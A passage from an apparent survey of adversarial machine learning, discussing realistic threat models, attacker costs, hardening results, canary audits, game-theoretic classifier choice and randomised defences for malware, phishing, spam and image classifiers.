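Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input from the data and may change it only slightly. The researchers looked for a real system in which an attacker would need the change to be imperceptible and found no convincing example. People who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

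An attacker may not need to alter inputs at all, and can instead submit them unchanged and hope for an error, which is called the test set attack. Hardening a classifier often makes this attack more likely to succeed because it lowers clean accuracy. With 20 independent inputs, the attacker gets at least one error 64% of the time from the ordinary classifier above and 95% of the time from the hardened one. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, partly disagrees with the others. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against many models.

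Robustness to small changes may also not carry over to large changes that preserve the content. Gilmer and colleagues took the best available defence for handwritten digits, a network trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and altered only the background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change. A person could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy was 0%. Drawing a random line across each image was also an effective attack, which took a median of six queries and required no knowledge of the network.

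The best-known evidence about real attackers comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They also studied data from a security company's phishing detector, which had classified about 9,000 web pages with low confidence in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used tricks that were decades old.

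This evidence covers only pages that the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had pushed a page far past the decision boundary, the detector would have confidently labeled it "legitimate", and the page would not be in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detection but relies on their paper for it, so it adds no independent evidence.

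Choosing by the worst case also leaves out what an attack costs the attacker. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. The winners' attack looks cheaper if only queries are counted, but a criminal who pays for people's time might prefer the other. *SpacePhish* (2022) similarly argues that attackers try to evade a detector only when doing so is worthwhile, so worst cases are the exception. Costs can fall, though, because the AI agents that already break some published defences could give an unskilled attacker methods that once required a specialist.

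The model is also rarely the only defence. Facebook's spam detection uses several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries, and few events reach the deep learning models at the bottom. Simulating an attack on one of those models alone may therefore overstate what a spammer could achieve. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues make the same criticism of research that studies models in isolation in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. The designer can instead run the simulated attack against the whole system.

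### Does hardening against unrealistic attacks help?

An unrealistic attack could still be useful if a model hardened against it also resisted realistic ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on three tasks. For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack was PGD, whose results all broke basic rules of network traffic, and the realistic one kept related features consistent. For Windows malware, the unrealistic attack was again PGD, and the realistic one edited actual files and checked that they still ran. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack:

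| Task | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic attacks | Hardened on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The botnet result is encouraging because PGD was about eight times faster than the realistic attack. For malware, using four times as many unrealistic examples made no difference. Adding limits on which features could change and on how they depend on each other did not help either.

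Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the directions in which the attacks move inputs. The average cosine similarity between the realistic and unrealistic changes was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets but 0.39 for malware, where the realistic attack also moved the files much further. Direction can't be the whole explanation, because the similarity for text was about 0.9 and hardening still helped only partly. The misspelled texts were bunched together in the model's internal representation, while the realistic ones were more spread out.

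The last column probably overstates robustness somewhat, because each model was mostly tested against the attack used to harden it. For text, however, the protection extended to a second synonym-based attack. The malware detector was a random forest, which has no useful gradient, so the researchers ran PGD on a separate neural network. Some of the failure in the malware result may come from that mismatch.

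A designer can check for this problem before relying on a fast attack. Generating one realistic malware example took 45 seconds on average, so a designer can generate a few hundred in several hours, which is enough to compare directions and test the leading candidates. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help at a small scale, more of them won't help either.

### For and against assuming full knowledge

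Assuming a full-knowledge attacker is usually justified on the grounds that secrets leak, and that a perfect full-knowledge attack gives an upper bound on the damage any less informed attacker could do. That bound also covers attackers who guess which changes to make instead of computing them. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) represents an attacker without gradients by keeping the same search but choosing the candidate changes at random.

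The limit holds only if both attackers may make the same changes. An attacker can knock over a stop sign without knowing anything about the model, and results about small pixel changes don't limit that attack. Much of the criticism from Gilmer and colleagues is therefore about which changes are permitted, and a designer can accept it and still assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. The assumptions of full knowledge and small changes are easy to confuse because the same papers usually make both.

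A better argument against assuming full knowledge is that the limit may be far from what actually happens. Suppose two candidates have these robust accuracies:

| Candidate | Attacker has the model | Attacker has only a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| F | 40% | 55% |
| G | 30% | 75% |

The worst-case rule picks F, but if the model stays secret for a share $s$ of its working life, average robust accuracy is $40+15s$ for F and $30+45s$ for G, so G is better when $s$ is above one third. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge are valuable because such attackers are more common.

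How long a model stays secret depends on where it runs. Antivirus software on an attacker's own computer should be treated as known from the first day, which favours F. A model behind a company's servers may stay secret for years, and G is then a reasonable choice if the company can replace it quickly. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who can respond has a large advantage over any attack that doesn't depend on the model, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. However, it is difficult to notice in time that an attacker has obtained the model.

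### Averages hide the easiest inputs

Robust accuracy takes the worst case over changes to each input, then averages over the inputs. Suppose detector A catches 60% of attacked files in each of five equally common malware families, while detector B catches 85% in four of the families and none in the fifth. B has the higher average, 68%, but an attacker who can use any family will choose the fifth and always get through.

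Jung and Szyller look for weak spots of this kind by planting "canaries", deliberately mislabelled training examples. The idea comes from audits of privacy-preserving training. Their procedure is:

1. Train a reference model on the original data.
2. For each training image, find the wrong class with the highest score and compute the true class's lead over it, $m(x)$.
3. Estimate how much of that lead would survive an L-infinity attack with budget $\varepsilon$, using $m(x)-\varepsilon\|\nabla m(x)\|_1$.
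4. Take the images with the lowest estimates, usually 1% of the training set, and replace their labels with the wrong class from step 2.
5. Train the defended model on the altered data and keep the canaries that it has learned to mislabel.
6. Attack those canaries and count how often a change within the budget brings back the original label.

These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 1% canaries and a budget of 8/255. MART is a form of adversarial training that puts extra weight on misclassified examples:

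| Defence | Robust accuracy on test images | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

With ordinary adversarial training, half the budget was enough to restore 61% of the learned canaries. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation misses systematic weaknesses and that defences with similar robust accuracy can differ greatly in the audit.

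Both conclusions need caution, because restoring a canary's label corrects a mistake that the auditor planted, whereas an evasion attack causes one. A mislabelled picture of a cat is usually surrounded by correctly labelled cats, so a small change should often be enough to restore the correct label. The gap between 91% and 37% therefore doesn't measure how many vulnerable inputs the standard test missed. Attacking ordinary images with equally low estimates in step 3 would give a fairer comparison.

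The apparent advantage of TRADES also depends on the denominator. Of all the canaries planted, about 61% were restored for adversarial training, 71% for MART and 63% for TRADES. On ImageNet, MART and TRADES learned only 2% to 3% of the canaries, so their restoration rates of over 90% apply to a small and unusual group.

The audit also covered two certified defences. With randomised smoothing, the average certified L2 radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. With CROWN-IBP, which proves robustness by computing bounds on a network's outputs, the average L-infinity radius was 0.046 for ordinary images and 0.009 for canaries. About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had no certified radius. No attack restored a canary within its certified radius, so the guarantees held even on inputs chosen to be difficult. But certified accuracy is also an average, and a good average can include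 inputs with little or no protection.

A designer can find many of the inputs that are easiest to attack without planting anything. The attacks behind a security evaluation curve already give the smallest successful change for each input. Sorting these changes by size and checking which malware families, senders or image classes have the smallest ones would expose detector B's weakness.

### When attackers respond to the chosen model

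Brückner and Scheffer model the choice of a classifier as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The designer moves first by choosing the classifier's parameters $w$. The attacker then turns the data $D$ into $D'$ in whatever way minimises the attacker's own cost $A$. The designer's cost is $L$, so the best choice is

$$w^*\in\arg\min_w\;\max_{D'\in B(w)}L(w,D'),\qquad B(w)=\arg\min_{D'}A(w,D').$$

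The maximum matters only when several responses are equally good for the attacker. If the attacker only wants to harm the designer, so that $A=-L$ within the attack budget, the problem becomes the usual min-max problem. But a fraudster wants to make money, and the most profitable attack may not cause the most errors.

In the simplest version, each sender wants a low spam score but incurs a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the original and changed messages. The best response to a linear filter lowers every score by $\|w\|^2/\rho$, where $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. With weights $(2,1)$ and $\rho=10$, scores fall by 0.5. An SVM is normally trained to give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate mail a score of at most −1. To allow for the fall, the designer changes these targets to at least 1.5 and at most −0.5 before the senders respond.

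One study compared seven methods on four email collections, training on a small sample of the oldest messages and testing on later ones. A Stackelberg filter that modelled the sender's interests did significantly better than the worst-case version in 48 comparisons and significantly worse in 9. The worst-case version still beat an ordinary SVM in 50 comparisons and lost in 8. The spammers had never faced these filters, so the experiment shows that modelling their interests helped to predict how spam would change, but not how they would have responded to the filters.

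The same reasoning can change which ready-made classifier to choose. Suppose that, for the two at the start of this section, an attempt costs the attacker half of what a success is worth. Attacking is then worthwhile against the ordinary classifier but not against the hardened one. A designer who commits to the hardened classifier gets 86% accuracy because no one attacks, while the ordinary one gives $95-90p$ percent. The hardened classifier is better once attackers would manipulate more than 10% of inputs, instead of 15%.

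A third classifier might have 90% clean and 52% robust accuracy. Attacks on it would succeed 48% of the time, so they would be unprofitable too, and its clean accuracy would be 4 points higher than the hardened classifier's. The worst-case rule would reject it for being 3 points less robust. But choosing it requires knowing the attacker's costs quite precisely. If an attempt cost 46% of the value of a success instead of 50%, attacks on the third classifier would be profitable and attacks on the hardened one still would not.

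### Mixing classifiers at random

A designer who must move first can avoid being predictable by choosing a classifier at random for each input. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with points on a line. Half the points are at 0 and belong to class −1. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, and these belong to class +1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier assigns class +1 only to points left of −0.5, and the other only to points right of 0.5.

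The attacker can move every class +1 point to 0, where both classifiers get it wrong. For the points that start at 0, the attacker has to pick a side, which gives these total error rates:

| | Attacker moves them left | Attacker moves them right |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 100% | 50% |
| Second classifier | 50% | 100% |
| Either one, by coin toss | 75% | 75% |

Both classifiers have a worst-case error of 100%, and choosing between them by coin toss lowers it to 75%. A classifier that always answers −1 is wrong only 50% of the time, whatever the attacker does. No classifier, random or not, can guarantee a lower error, because the attacker can move all the points to 0 and make the classes indistinguishable. The coin toss helped only because the candidates did not include a better classifier.

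Meunier and colleagues prove that a designer who may randomise loses essentially nothing by moving first. The lowest worst-case error that random mixtures can approach equals the error that the attacker could force by moving first:

$$\inf_\mu\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}[\ell]=\max_Q\inf_\mu\;\mathbb{E}[\ell],$$

where $\mu$ is the mixture of classifiers, $Q$ the attacked data and $\ell$ the loss. This doesn't mean that a mixture always beats the best single classifier, as the example shows.

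In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that for any single classifier, some mixture of classifiers does better against an attacker who is penalized for each attack. They start with one classifier, find the best attack on it, and add a second classifier that does as well as possible against that attack. Attacks on the first then tend to fail on the second. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement.

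In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the mixture used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, 20% of the time. They report 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone, at a cost of 3 points of clean accuracy. The 55% appears to be too high. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first is as robust as the network trained alone, its accuracy falls to 42%. Even if the second network then labelled every image correctly, the mixture's accuracy would be

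$$0.8\times42\%+0.2\times100\%=53.6\%.$$

The same calculation gives at most 48% for their strongest L2 attack, but they report 53%. Their attack on the mixture was therefore probably too weak, as in earlier tests of randomised defences, even though it was designed for mixtures and was given the exact probabilities.

If the designer already has a table of accuracies $A_a(h)$ for each classifier $h$ under each attack $a$, finding the best mixture is easy. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) turns the problem into a finite game that linear programming can solve. The designer chooses probabilities $q_h$ that add up to 1 and maximises $v$ subject to

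$$\sum_h q_h A_a(h)\ge v\quad\text{for every attack }a.$$

The answer is only as good as the list of attacks, which should include some that target the whole mixture, since one altered input may fool several classifiers. An attacker could also resubmit a file until a weaker classifier checks it. The designer could prevent this by using a secret key to tie the choice of classifier to the file's contents, but the attacker could then change one irrelevant byte to get another chance at a weaker classifier.
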